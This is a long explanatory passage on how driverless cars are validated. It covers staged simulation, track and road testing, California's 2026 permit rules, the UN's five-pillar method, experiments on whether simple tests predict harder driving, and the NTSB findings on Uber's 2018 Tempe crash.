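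Eight of the nine described X-in-the-loop testing, which replaces simulated parts with real ones step by step. Engineers start with a model of the system, then run its actual software, then add the car's hardware, and finally use a whole vehicle. Faults are easier to trace in the early steps because fewer parts are involved. If a simulated car turns correctly when its software runs on an office computer but hesitates when the software runs on the car's own computer, the engineers would first look for a timing problem.

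Interviewees said that a simulator suitable for testing planning might be unsuitable for testing perception, because shadows, reflections and materials are hard to reproduce. Engineers might therefore trust a simulation to show which gaps in traffic a driverless car accepts, but not whether it can see another road user against a low sun.

Engineers may also change the software when they move it to the vehicle's smaller computer. They may store a neural network's numbers less precisely or remove some of its connections, and an engineer at a British company explained that the network may then behave differently. Engineers have to test it in simulation again, because the adapted network may not be quite the same as the one that passed 31,350 simulated left turns.

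Teams go back to earlier steps as software and scenarios change, much as the Boss team did in 2007. The hardest faults to handle are those that appear once and don't return. A tester in China described critical failures that the team could not reproduce under identical conditions, and no interviewee had a general solution. Such failures are a particular problem for staged validation because engineers who can't reproduce a fault can't easily show that they have fixed it before the next stage.

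The interviewees also had doubts about the scenarios. Companies expand their scenario collections with recordings from the road and with software that searches for dangerous cases. But one engineering manager warned that such software can produce situations unlike real driving. For example, if the software earns a reward for every crash, it might make another car accelerate straight at the car being tested, which would show little about the tested car's judgement. None of them reported an established way to tell whether a collection is realistic or complete enough.

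### How the companies decide to stop

An engineering manager in Belgium compared results with requirements set before the tests began. Others looked at performance and how much of the range of scenarios they had covered. When these measures were inconclusive, two interviewees relied partly on experience. Two others said time and resources also influenced how much testing took place.

Setting requirements in advance protects against wishful thinking. If a team decides beforehand that its car must keep a margin of 1.5 seconds in 99.9% of simulated turns, it can't easily persuade itself later that 99% is enough. The requirement may still be poor, but other people can see it and object.

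Two interviewees described a test based on "data saturation", in which a company keeps driving until it has enough data and the car's behaviour stays consistent with expectations as the miles accumulate. One interviewee's company released its system in phases, each with its own mileage target. The other interviewee said it was hard to know how much road data would show that a system was mature. Data saturation is a reasonable way to check whether common faults have stopped appearing, but it is weak evidence about rare ones.

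As criteria for the final decision, the interviewees mentioned collision avoidance, success rates, coverage, regulation and certification. The managing director of a small Japanese company regarded certification scenarios as a minimum and comparison with human driving statistics as a higher standard. One company used goal structuring notation, a diagram that links each safety claim to the evidence for it. The diagram makes gaps in the argument easier to spot, but its top claim is still that the car is "safe enough", and no interviewee had a generally effective way to decide what that means.

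Companies rarely publish comparable results or details of their sensors and evaluation procedures, so they can't easily learn from one another, and an outsider can't tell whether one company's "mature" system would meet another's standard.

The researchers relied on what nine people told them and did not watch any tests or inspect any records. An employee may describe the official procedure rather than what happens when a launch date is close. The researchers found seven of the nine through existing contacts, and none of the nine worked in the United States, where Waymo has most of its service. Because the study included only one person per company, it can't show how common a practice is, or even whether a colleague would describe it the same way.

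Interviews can't show whether any of these methods make cars safer. That would require comparing how companies tested their cars with how the cars later performed. Song and colleagues propose a six-stage testing process based on the interviews, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated it in an industrial project.

### California's three permits

Regulators can require companies to test in a fixed order, even where companies prefer a flexible one. California adopted rules on 28 April 2026 that require companies to test with a driver, then without one, and only then apply for commercial deployment, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The deployment rules are in the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

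| Permit for a driverless vehicle | Earlier public-road testing, light vehicles | Earlier public-road testing, heavy goods vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a test driver | None | None |
| Driverless testing | 50,000 miles with a test driver | 500,000 miles with a test driver |
| Deployment | A further 50,000 miles without a driver | A further 500,000 miles without a driver |

A goods vehicle counts as heavy at 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more. A company can drive up to 400,000 of each 500,000 miles outside California if it supplies the same reports, but it must drive at least 100,000 within the state in the intended operational design domain (ODD). Vehicles with a top speed between 20 and 25 mph need only 10,000 miles in each phase.

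To get the first permit, before using public roads, a company must test the vehicle in controlled conditions that resemble each intended operational design domain as closely as practicable, and reasonably determine that the vehicle is safe to operate there. Simulation or track work therefore comes before road testing, but the company decides whether the car has passed, rather than an outside examiner.

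The mileage must cover the whole ODD, so a company can't drive all 50,000 miles around one quiet block. But a car can meet the mileage minimum without facing many difficult situations. Suppose it makes an unprotected left turn every 5 miles, and 1 turn in 500 involves a blocked view and a fast oncoming car. In 50,000 miles it would make 10,000 left turns, but only about 20 of the difficult ones. If it had a 1 in 20 chance of misjudging each of those, it would still have a 36% chance of getting them all right. The minimum also adds little delay for a large company, since 20 cars that each drove 100 miles a day would finish in 25 days. As the earlier calculations showed, driving that distance can expose frequent faults but not even a high rate of fatal crashes.

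Besides mileage, the DMV requires a company that applies for a driverless test permit to report its crashes, hard braking and system failures from the previous year. Failures include each time a test driver took over because the system could no longer drive reliably. The company must report these takeovers even if a simulation suggests that nothing bad would have happened. It is less clear whether a takeover counts as a failure when nothing has malfunctioned and the driver dislikes the gap that the software has chosen.

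For deployment, companies with Level 4 cars report immobilizations instead of takeovers, since there is no longer anyone in the car to take over. A company therefore collects data on how often a person had to help during its first 50,000 miles, and on how often the car got stuck during the next 50,000.

At every stage, the company must also describe its safety case and explain how its testing covers both known dangerous scenarios and those nobody has identified yet. The DMV may ask outside experts to review this description. A company that tests with a driver can leave out some parts, such as remote assistance and preventing misuse by passengers, but must add them before testing without one. This comes closer than a mileage minimum to what London and Danks wanted, because the reviewer sees how the company connects its tests to the streets where it intends to operate.

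Companies can't charge the public for rides during either test phase. A deployment permit lifts that restriction under the DMV's rules, but a company may need other licences to run a taxi service.

### Which changes require new miles

California has a rule for separating major changes from minor ones, which London and Danks's scheme lacked. A company with a driverless test permit must apply to modify it before it does any of the following:

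- changes the vehicle's SAE level of automation
- adds a new type of road
- raises the maximum speed by more than 15 mph
- adds a new geographic area
- changes the days or hours of operation
- removes or alters a restriction, such as a ban on driving in heavy rain
- adds a different make or model of vehicle

A company has to return to supervised testing before it can extend its driverless testing. To apply for the extension, a light-vehicle company needs a safety case and at least 25,000 miles with a test driver, half the original minimum. Heavy goods vehicles need 250,000 miles. To amend a deployment permit, a company needs the same mileage but can drive it with or without a test driver.

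The list is clear and easy to apply, but it measures the size of a change crudely, requiring the same mileage for one extra evening hour as for a first freeway. The new miles must cover the ODD, but the rule doesn't set a share to be driven in the new conditions, so a taxi company expanding into District B could drive few of those miles among the trams and hills.

The speed threshold has a similar weakness. An increase must exceed 15 mph to trigger a modification by itself, so raising the limit from 35 to 50 mph wouldn't trigger one. But braking distance rises with the square of speed, so the car would need about twice as far to stop.

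The list also leaves out software updates. The company must give the software version in each vehicle when it applies for a permit, but an update to how the car judges left turns isn't among the seven changes. One altered line of code therefore doesn't cancel all earlier testing, but the DMV depends on the company to notice when an update needs more testing than usual.

The new rules also let the DMV move a company back to an earlier stage without cancelling its permit. It can reduce the fleet, the area or the hours of operation, or require a test driver in certain conditions. To have a restriction lifted, the company must submit data showing how it has dealt with the problem. The DMV can therefore respond to a fault without stopping all testing, and can choose which stage the company returns to based on the fault.

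California's rules also refer to two federal requirements. Vehicles must meet the federal motor vehicle safety standards or have an exemption, which especially affects companies that want to remove the steering wheel and pedals. Companies must also report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration under a federal order. California uses the June 2025 version of that order for its own reports and will keep requiring the same information if the federal government withdraws it. Neither requirement sets a sequence for simulation, track and road tests, so California's sequence comes from the state.

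### The UN's five kinds of evidence

A working party of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe has taken a different approach, the New Assessment/Test Method, which has five "pillars": simulation, track tests, public-road tests, an audit of the company's procedures, and monitoring once the cars are in service. Op den Camp and de Gelder wrote in 2025 that the working party was still developing the method and did not supply the tools needed to carry it out. They set out a practical version.

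A tester starts with the car's operational design domain (ODD) and the legal requirements, then searches databases for scenarios that could occur in the ODD. The tester turns these scenarios into tests and assigns each one to simulation, a track or the road. After the tests, the authority considers whether the car responded properly and whether the scenarios covered enough of the ODD. It may then approve the car for public roads, perhaps only for large-scale testing at first.

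Finding enough scenarios is a large part of the work. Many databases store scenarios in their own format and cover only one country or region. A database from a city without trams, for example, would contain no left turns across tram tracks. The European research project SUNRISE developed a way to search several databases at once. Its successor, SYNERGIES, is developing measures of how well the selected scenarios represent an ODD.

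The legal requirements differ in how precisely a tester can check them. Op den Camp and de Gelder take their examples from an existing UN regulation, number 157, but the same distinctions apply to the left turn:

| Type of requirement | Example for the left turn | How a company could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | A leaves at least 1.5 seconds to spare | A pass or fail for each test |
| General | A causes no collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable | An argument backed by statistics and tests |
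| Soft | A avoids confusing other drivers | A description of its behaviour, with test reports |

The general requirement is the hardest to settle. Suppose A sees 100 m of empty road and sets off, and B comes into view at 30 m/s (108 km/h). B arrives in 3.3 seconds, before A can finish its 4-second turn. A careful human driver might have done the same as A, so the collision may not have been preventable by that standard. But if traffic records show that people often drive at that speed there, the authority could call it foreseeable and expect A to wait for a better view.

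European Union rules compare an automated driving system with a "competent and carefully driven" manual vehicle, but someone still has to define competence in numbers. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe early work in which expert assessors rate how well people drive, so that researchers can derive acceptable ranges from the ratings. So far the researchers have demonstrated the method for following distances on highways. Extending it to junctions and to the driving habits of different countries would take much more work.

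Other benchmarks cover the car's overall risk. One requires fewer injuries and deaths than with a modern human-driven vehicle. Another, known by its French acronym GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as good as existing or earlier ones. A regulator could apply the second benchmark to a software update by comparing the new version with the old, although the new version would pass easily if the old one was poor.

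California's minimums ensure some real driving at every stage, whereas the UN method makes the choice of scenarios part of the evidence. In Op den Camp and de Gelder's version, a company couldn't rely on 50,000 uneventful miles if its tests contained no left turns with a blocked view, though reviewers would have to notice that such turns were missing. A regulator could combine the two approaches by requiring a minimum mileage and a minimum number of encounters with each important type of scenario.

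Unlike the interview study, the audit can check whether a company follows the procedures it describes. In-service monitoring then looks for behaviour that differs from what the approval tests led the authority to expect. If car A left at least 1.5 seconds to spare in its tests, but after an update the fleet begins to leave only half a second, monitoring could reveal the change before one of those turns ends in a crash.

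## Experiments on whether simple tests predict harder driving

California's permits and the UN's method both assume that a car's results in earlier tests help predict its later driving. Researchers can check part of that assumption by repeating a simulated test with a real car, or by changing a test slightly to see whether the car still passes. Their experiments so far suggest that simple tests show a car's limitations more reliably than its abilities.

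### Two objections from Mobileye

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who designed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), had two reasons to doubt such tests. One is that new software may confuse human drivers in ways that a simulator checked against the old software doesn't reproduce. In their numerical example, the simulator's estimate of the old version's accident rate is within 10⁻⁹ per hour of the true figure. The new version has a 10⁻⁸ probability of doing something odd that causes a crash. The simulator shows no increase in accidents, although the true rate has risen by ten times that margin.

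They conclude that checking the simulator is as hard as checking the car. This is a strong objection to using simulation to prove that crashes are extremely rare, and it matters most for faults too rare for road testing to find. The fault in their example would cause one crash in 100 million hours, a hundredth of the rate of fatal accidents they give for human drivers. If it caused a crash every 10,000 hours instead, the simulator would still miss it, but 100 cars driving day and night would have a 95% chance of at least one such crash within 13 days.

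The other objection is to testing with lists of scenarios. Suppose a list includes left turns with an oncoming car 40, 60 and 80 m away. A team can adjust its software until the car passes all three, and the car may still misjudge one 70 m away. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues compare this to overfitting in machine learning, where a program fits its practice examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. They call the arguments for generalisation "weak at best" but offer no measurements.

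### A hesitant pedestrian in simulation and on a track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) measured how well simulated results carried over to a real car. They made a detailed digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test track in Concord, California. Their car was a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, a January 2019 version of Baidu's open-source driving software. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian walked into the road, hesitated, and walked on.

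The simulator tests varied how long the pedestrian waited before setting off, how far she walked before stopping, and how long she hesitated. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 m of the centre of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 m from the car's centre, so a run could be unsafe even if the car didn't touch her.

About 2% of the 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. Fremont and colleagues chose seven cases to repeat on the track, where a motorised platform pulled a dummy across the road. In simulation, two of the seven had been unsafe, three had been safe but similar to unsafe cases, and two had been safe and similar only to other safe cases.

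| Result in simulation | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distances on the track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2.2 m | 2.1 to 6.2 m | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe | 1.9 m | 1.6 to 3.2 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginally safe | 4.1 m | 7.2 to 7.9 m | 0 of 2 |
| Marginally safe | 4.8 m | 3.4 to 14.4 m | 0 of 5 |
| Marginally safe | 5.9 m | 1.9 to 6.4 m | 1 of 3 |
| Clearly safe | 5.5 m | 2.8 to 8.5 m | 0 of 3 |
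| Clearly safe | 6.0 m | 6.4 to 9.0 m | 0 of 2 |

Of the eight track runs based on unsafe simulations, five (62.5%) were unsafe, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs based on safe simulations, 14 (93.3%) were safe. Simulation was therefore a good way to choose track tests. Choosing cases at random would have been much less productive, since so few of the simulated cases were unsafe.

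The 93.3% is less reassuring than it sounds because the one failure among those 15 runs was a very near miss, with the shortest time to collision of all 23 runs, at 0.75 seconds. In simulation, the car had stayed 5.9 m away in that case, further than in one of the clearly safe cases, so a comfortable margin in simulation did not guarantee one on the track.

Safe simulations were also far more common than unsafe ones. If 1 in 15 of all the simulated passes had been unsafe on the track, that would be about 85 cases, compared with about 16 of the 26 or so simulated failures. Most of the dangerous cases would then have passed in simulation. The true number is probably lower, because two-thirds of the 15 track runs came from marginal cases. But only five track runs came from clearly safe cases, and even a car that was unsafe 45% of the time would have a 5% chance of completing five runs without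 a failure.

Fremont and colleagues replayed the car's data to find out why it had failed. In the collision, the car's software failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, it predicted that she would walk around the car. The other four unsafe runs were planning failures, in which the software kept switching between giving way and going ahead. A simulator can reproduce such planning failures without realistic images, which may partly explain why so many of the simulated failures recurred.

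Several factors may have caused the mismatches. Someone started the dummy by hand when a timer ran out, so its timing varied. GPS errors could change the car's starting position. The simulated lidar recorded fewer points than the real one, and the software ran on different computers. The simulated car also turned more sharply, perhaps because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope.

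To remove the timing problem, the team took four track runs, worked out exactly when the dummy had moved, and simulated each run five more times. At the worst point, the real and simulated paths still differed by roughly 5 to 11 metres or seconds, on a measure that combines errors in position and timing. The five simulations of the same run also differed from one another. Because the simulator was deterministic, this variation had to come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. Fremont and colleagues concluded that simulation alone was too inaccurate to provide guarantees about the real car.

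The experiment covered one manoeuvre, one car and software that is now more than seven years old, so its percentages don't apply to current driverless taxis. About eight people needed a full day to prepare and carry out roughly 25 runs.

### Four autopilots and three cars

The track study compared two versions of the same test. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) instead studied how an automated driving system (ADS) performs when the test itself changes. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, they ran 14,506 simulated cases on four open autopilots: the open-source driving systems Apollo and Autoware, and the autopilots built into the simulators Carla and LGSVL.

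Besides the tested car, each case had at most an arriving car, whose path the tested car had to join or cross, and a front car further along the tested car's route. The tested car had to merge, change lanes, cross a junction with a yield sign, or get through a traffic light. Each manoeuvre has a cautious phase, when the car approaches and perhaps waits, and a progress phase, when it commits and goes.

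Li and colleagues first established how quickly each car could brake and accelerate, then calculated how far away the arriving car had to be for the tested car to go safely, much like the 60 m limit for the left turn. They also calculated how far ahead the front car had to be for the tested car to have room to stop behind it. They then placed the other cars at distances above and below these limits. A safe response existed in every case, so a crash could not be explained by an impossible situation.

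Defects appeared in 27% of the cases, 3,962 in total. About 1,400 were collisions, and the rest included stopping inside a junction, entering a junction while another car was in it, and software failures. The cases were concentrated where mistakes were most likely, so the 27% isn't an estimate of how often the cars would fail in ordinary traffic.

| Manoeuvre | Apollo | Autoware | Carla | LGSVL |
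|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 1% | 18% | 9% | 32% |
| Changing lanes | 33% | 0% | 18% | 10% |
| Crossing at a yield sign | 55% | 39% | 47% | 58% |
| Crossing at a traffic light | 28% | 17% | 0% | 100% |

The table shows the share of each autopilot's cases with a defect. Good results in one manoeuvre poorly predicted results in another. Apollo was the best of the four at merging and the worst at changing lanes. The crossing tests were stricter because they also counted violations that caused no collision, but this doesn't explain why the autopilots' rankings changed between manoeuvres.

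A score of 0% can also be misleading. Autoware had no defects when changing lanes because it did not change lanes in any of its 381 cases. Carla had no defects at traffic lights, partly because it did not cross when it approached at 10 m/s or more, even when it could have crossed safely.

Most failures occurred when an autopilot switched from waiting to going. For example, in tests of merging from a standstill with the front car at least 40 m away, Carla waited if the arriving car was up to 13.8 m from the merging point and merged without crashing if it was at least 24.4 m away. At every distance tested in between, Carla pulled out and crashed. This band is about 10 m wide, and the tests covered distances up to 320 m. A tester who tried 20 distances at random would have a better than even chance of missing the band and concluding that Carla could merge safely.

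Carla also crashed when it approached the merge at 5 m/s, but not at 10 or 15 m/s. A slow car takes longer to reach the speed of traffic, so merging slowly can be harder than merging fast. A developer who tested low speeds first, assuming they were easier, would have started with the harder case.

A failure with so few cars is informative because it has few possible causes. The simulator gave each autopilot the positions and speeds of the other cars, so these were mistakes in judgement rather than perception. Busy traffic also contains many of the same encounters, so a car that can't merge safely in front of one other car will probably have trouble among ten, although slower traffic might sometimes hide the fault.

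Passing was less informative, partly because some of the simulated cars were unrealistic. Carla could stop from 5 m/s in 0.8 m, which requires braking of about 15.6 m/s², one and a half times as strong as the very hard braking in the earlier motorway example. Brakes that strong let a car correct mistakes that would cause a crash on a real road.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that companies may build their autopilots much more carefully than these open ones, so we can't infer from these results how often a Waymo or Apollo Go taxi would make the same mistakes. The results do show that software capable of driving whole routes can fail in a scene with three cars.

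### When passing one test should cover others

Li and colleagues still think that simple tests could eventually support claims about complicated journeys. A journey is a series of merges, crossings and stretches of open road, and at each point the car only has to deal with the few vehicles that affect its path. If it handles every type of encounter safely, it should handle the whole series. Li and colleagues cite a mathematical result by Bozga and Sifakis that supports this under certain assumptions about the autopilot.

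This is the best theoretical argument for testing simple scenarios first. But it works only if passing one test shows that the car would also pass many untested cases, since nobody can try every combination of speed and distance. In their 2025 paper on what matters in testing, Li and colleagues name two properties that would make this possible.

The researchers call an autopilot rational if passing a hard test means it would also pass easier ones of the same kind. For example, a rational autopilot that merges safely when an approaching car is 40 m away will also merge safely when the car is 60 m away. A tester could then run only the hardest feasible cases.

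The other property is determinacy. If the car completes a manoeuvre from one starting point, it should also succeed when a test starts it partway through. For example, suppose a car starts 50 m from a junction, is travelling at 8 m/s when it is 30 m away, and crosses safely. It should also cross safely in a new test that starts it 30 m away at 8 m/s, with the other cars where they were at that moment in the first test. Without determinacy, every starting point needs a separate test.

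Most of the eight open autopilots in the 2025 tests lacked these properties. Apollo had already shown signs of the problem in the 2024 tests. When merging at 15 m/s, it went ahead at some distances but held back at larger ones, where it had more room. Results also varied among Fremont and colleagues' identical simulations, which suggests that an autopilot may respond differently to the same situation.

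This is direct evidence for the objection that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues made without data. If an autopilot can pass a hard case and fail an easier one, a regulator can't infer that it is safe in easy cases because it passed a few hard ones. Inferring safety in hard cases from easy ones has even less support, since even a rational autopilot could pass the easy cases and fail the hard ones.

Designers could make simple tests more reliable predictors of harder driving. Li and colleagues recommend building autopilots to be rational and determinate from the start, and in their 2024 paper they suggest using AI only for perception and conventional programming for decisions. That would make testing easier, but it conflicts with the end-to-end designs that Tesla and others use. It also wouldn't help with faults in perception, such as failing to detect a pedestrian at dusk whom the car would detect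 at noon.

Li and colleagues warn that many test methods cause "false rejection" by creating situations that no car could handle, such as another vehicle swerving across the road at the last moment. A failed test is therefore strong evidence of a fault only if the tester can show that the car could have responded safely.

### When the planned test never happens

A simulated test can also go wrong because the tested car doesn't drive as the tester expected. Suppose the tester times an oncoming car to reach a junction just as the tested car starts its left turn. If the tested car approaches more cautiously than expected, the oncoming car may already have gone, so the tested car turns across an empty road and appears to pass the test.

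*Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (Rong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this closed-loop drift. "Closed-loop" means the tested car's actions affect what happens next, as on a real road. The paper's program monitors the simulation and adjusts the other cars so that the planned encounter still happens. It can change a car's speed or route, or give its role to a better-placed car.

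The researchers scored whether each scenario ran as planned separately from how the tested car performed. The cars had to start in the right arrangement, another car had to make the planned move, and the conflict had to occur. The tested car's response counted as a response to that scenario only if all three happened.

Researchers compared methods by tuning each one with a basic driving program, then testing it with a more assertive version and a more cautious one. A conventional scripted method completed all three steps with both versions in only one of six types of scenario, and in the left-turn scenario it got no further than the starting arrangement. The new program completed all three steps in all six types.

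This is a small experiment, and the team designed both the winning program and the scoring. But it reveals a problem related to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' worry that simulated drivers might react wrongly to new software. Even a modest change in how the tested car drove could prevent the test from taking place, so a company that reruns its old scenarios after an update needs to check that the encounters still occur.

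The effect on test results can be large. Suppose a car fails 5 of 100 simulated left turns, but the oncoming car arrived at the wrong time in 40 of the turns it passed. Only 60 turns were valid tests, so the failure rate is 8.3% rather than 5%. If the oncoming car arrived at the wrong time much more often with a cautious version of the software than with a bold one, the comparison between the two versions would also be unfair.

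Rong and colleagues also tested three learned driving programs that do well on an established benchmark, Bench2Drive. In conflicts at junctions, only one of them, PlanT 2.0, properly stopped and waited until the way was clear. The other two relied on evasive manoeuvres. PlanT 2.0 had an advantage because it receives information about the surrounding traffic directly from the simulator, while the others work from camera images. Still, the three programs dealt with a harder situation very differently despite their good benchmark scores.

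The program that controls the traffic makes the tests less realistic because it deliberately steers other cars towards a collision, which few human drivers do. Some of these collisions may be impossible to avoid. When the team made the tests easier by leaving more time before the collision, PlanT 2.0 passed more often. All the tests ran in the Carla simulator, so they don't show how any of the driving programs would control a real car.

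### Making dangerous events more common

Dangerous encounters are rare in realistic simulated traffic too, so testers can save time by searching for them. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (Awasthi, Imran and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that starts by simulating a few cases and scoring how close each came to a crash. A statistical model uses these scores to estimate how dangerous every untried case would be and how uncertain each estimate is. The computer then simulates a case that looks dangerous or whose estimate is very uncertain, updates the model, and repeats the process.

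The search found failures using 1% to 10% of the simulations that a full grid of cases required. However, Awasthi and colleagues tested it only on their own planning software, on a straight two-lane highway. They could also stop once the search had found a failure in each dangerous region that the grid had already revealed. A team testing a new car doesn't have those grid results, so it can't be sure when to stop.

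Another method is to train the simulated drivers to make the tested car fail. They learn by trial and error, earning a reward when it does. Awasthi and colleagues cite one such system that found failures 92% faster than fixed tests. They point out that engineers have to retrain the drivers whenever the tested software changes, a serious drawback for a company that updates its cars often.

Searches like these can find faults, but they don't show how often a car would crash in normal traffic. Testers can recover that rate if they know how much more common they have made each dangerous event. The technique, called importance sampling, gives each result a weight:

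weight = probability in normal traffic / probability in the test

Suppose an oncoming driver speeds up to beat a changing light in 1 of every 10,000 left turns. The tested car crashes in a tenth of those turns and never in the others, so its true crash rate is 1 in 100,000 turns. In ordinary simulated traffic, a tester would need about a million turns to see ten crashes.

Now suppose the tester makes the driver speed up in half of the turns. Only 200 turns are needed for ten crashes, which is 5,000 times fewer. Each crash gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, and the estimated crash rate is:

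10 × 0.0002 / 200 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

The answer is right because the weight exactly cancels the exaggeration. In principle, a simulator could therefore estimate a very low crash rate from a manageable number of runs, which could solve much of the mileage problem.

But the method also depends on knowing how real people drive. If drivers actually speed up in 1 of every 1,000 turns, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate. Weighting also can't correct for events that the simulation never includes, such as the confused drivers in the example from Mobileye. When a run contains many altered choices, testers multiply their weights together, and a few runs with very large weights can then dominate the estimate, so it is better to alter the traffic only at moments when it could lead to a crash.

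Deciding which moments matter may require a model of the tested car. Fremont and colleagues describe earlier work by Feng and colleagues that selected test scenarios using a stand-in model built from data on human driving. They warn that such a model may not capture the behaviour of complex driving software. If a car has a fault that human drivers don't have, a search guided by human mistakes could easily miss it.

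### How much to infer from a failure or a pass

Engineers can learn more from a car failing a simple test than from it passing. Suppose a sound car fails a fair, simple test 1% of the time and a faulty car fails it 30% of the time. If engineers start out thinking their car is equally likely to be sound or faulty, a failure raises the probability that it is faulty from 50% to 97%, while a pass lowers it only to 41%.

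Ten passes in independent tests would reduce the probability of a fault to about 3%, so repeated passes can be good evidence that this fault is absent. But if the fault appears only in snow, a faulty car passes on a dry track as often as a sound one, and even a thousand passes leave the probability at 50%. More tests in easy conditions help detect only the faults that can appear in those conditions.

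In Fremont and colleagues' experiments, a simulated failure was more informative than a simulated pass. The share of unsafe track runs was 5 in 8 after a simulated failure, compared with 1 in 15 after a simulated pass. Passes carried over to the track more often than failures did, but most runs were safe to begin with, so a prediction of safety was likely to be correct. The track tests also repeated the same junction and the same hesitant pedestrian, so they measured how well results carry over from simulation to reality, not from simple driving to harder driving.

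The autopilot tests come closer to answering that question. They support the view that failing a simple, fair test reveals a real fault in the software, and they show that an autopilot that passes may still fail at a slightly different distance or speed. They provide weaker evidence that a fault found in a sparse scene will cause crashes in heavy traffic, because Li and colleagues didn't test the same autopilots on busy roads.

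A direct experiment would score many versions of one company's software in simple tests and compare those scores with how often each version later crashed or needed help in harder conditions. Driverless-taxi companies may already have much of the data, since they test each update before it reaches their cars. They would need to release the results for rejected versions too, at least from simulation, because comparing only the versions that passed couldn't show how much worse the others would have been.

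## What four incidents showed about the stages

Simulations and track tests cover only the situations someone chose to include. Incidents on public roads can reveal situations that these tests missed, or that a company knew about and relied on a person to handle. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents to find causes rather than assign blame, has examined three of the four cases below.

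| Incident | Stage | Human backup | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, March 2018 | Public-road testing | One test driver | A pedestrian died |
| Cruise, San Francisco, October 2023 | Driverless service | Remote staff | A pedestrian suffered serious injuries |
| Waymo, Austin and Atlanta, 2025–2026 | Driverless service | Remote assistance | Cars illegally passed stopped school buses |
| Waymo, Santa Monica, January 2026 | Driverless service | Remote assistance | A child suffered minor injuries |

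### Uber in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a main road. The automated driving system (ADS) was driving at about 44 mph on a dry street with working streetlights, and a test driver sat at the wheel. According to the car's data, reported in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

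| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown | Switching between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
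| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software based each prediction on an object's recorded movements and on the usual goal of that kind of object. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally continue along it. An unknown object had no assigned goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the recorded movements. The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but the software never kept a long enough record to predict that she would keep crossing.

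Uber's software also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from a person's movements, and only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

The software finally predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking because it was worried about false alarms. The test driver was supposed to take over during this time, but the car didn't alert her when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash altogether. By then braking couldn't, so the car sounded an alert, started to slow gently, and hit the woman at 39 mph.

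Removing the pause alone would not have slowed the car much. Uber capped automated braking at 7 m/s² and let it increase by only 5 m/s² each second, so reaching the cap took 1.4 seconds. Only 1.2 seconds remained before impact, so the car would still have hit the pedestrian at more than 30 mph.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever the ADS was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's walk across the road. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

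The test driver was the only safeguard left, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash. Uber had put two people in each car until autumn 2017, when it gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. Cameras in the cars faced the drivers, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video.

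The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It cited research showing that people spot an automated system's failures less reliably when they are rare. A test driver therefore tends to become a weaker safeguard as the car improves.

A closed-course test could have shown that Uber's software did not reliably handle pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Uber already had the equipment. It trained its test drivers on a track with motorised dummies, partly to prepare them for such pedestrians, and drivers told investigators that they routinely met them during tests. After the crash, the British organisation Thatcham Research recreated the scene on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. An ordinary Volvo of the same model, with its own emergency braking on, avoided the dummy or slowed significantly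 before hitting it.

Uber had not fixed the fault even though its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. If each trip covered the full 11.2-mile loop, they drove about 560,000 miles, 11 times what California now requires before a light vehicle can test without a driver. The crash record gave little warning. Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode since September 2016, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye had warned that the faults behind common mishaps may not be the ones that cause rare disasters.

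Uber stopped public-road testing the next day, and Arizona suspended its permission to test a week later. Uber resumed testing that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with a top speed of 25 mph. A car braking from 25 mph needs less than a third of the distance it needs from 45 mph. Each car again had two people in it, and a camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds.

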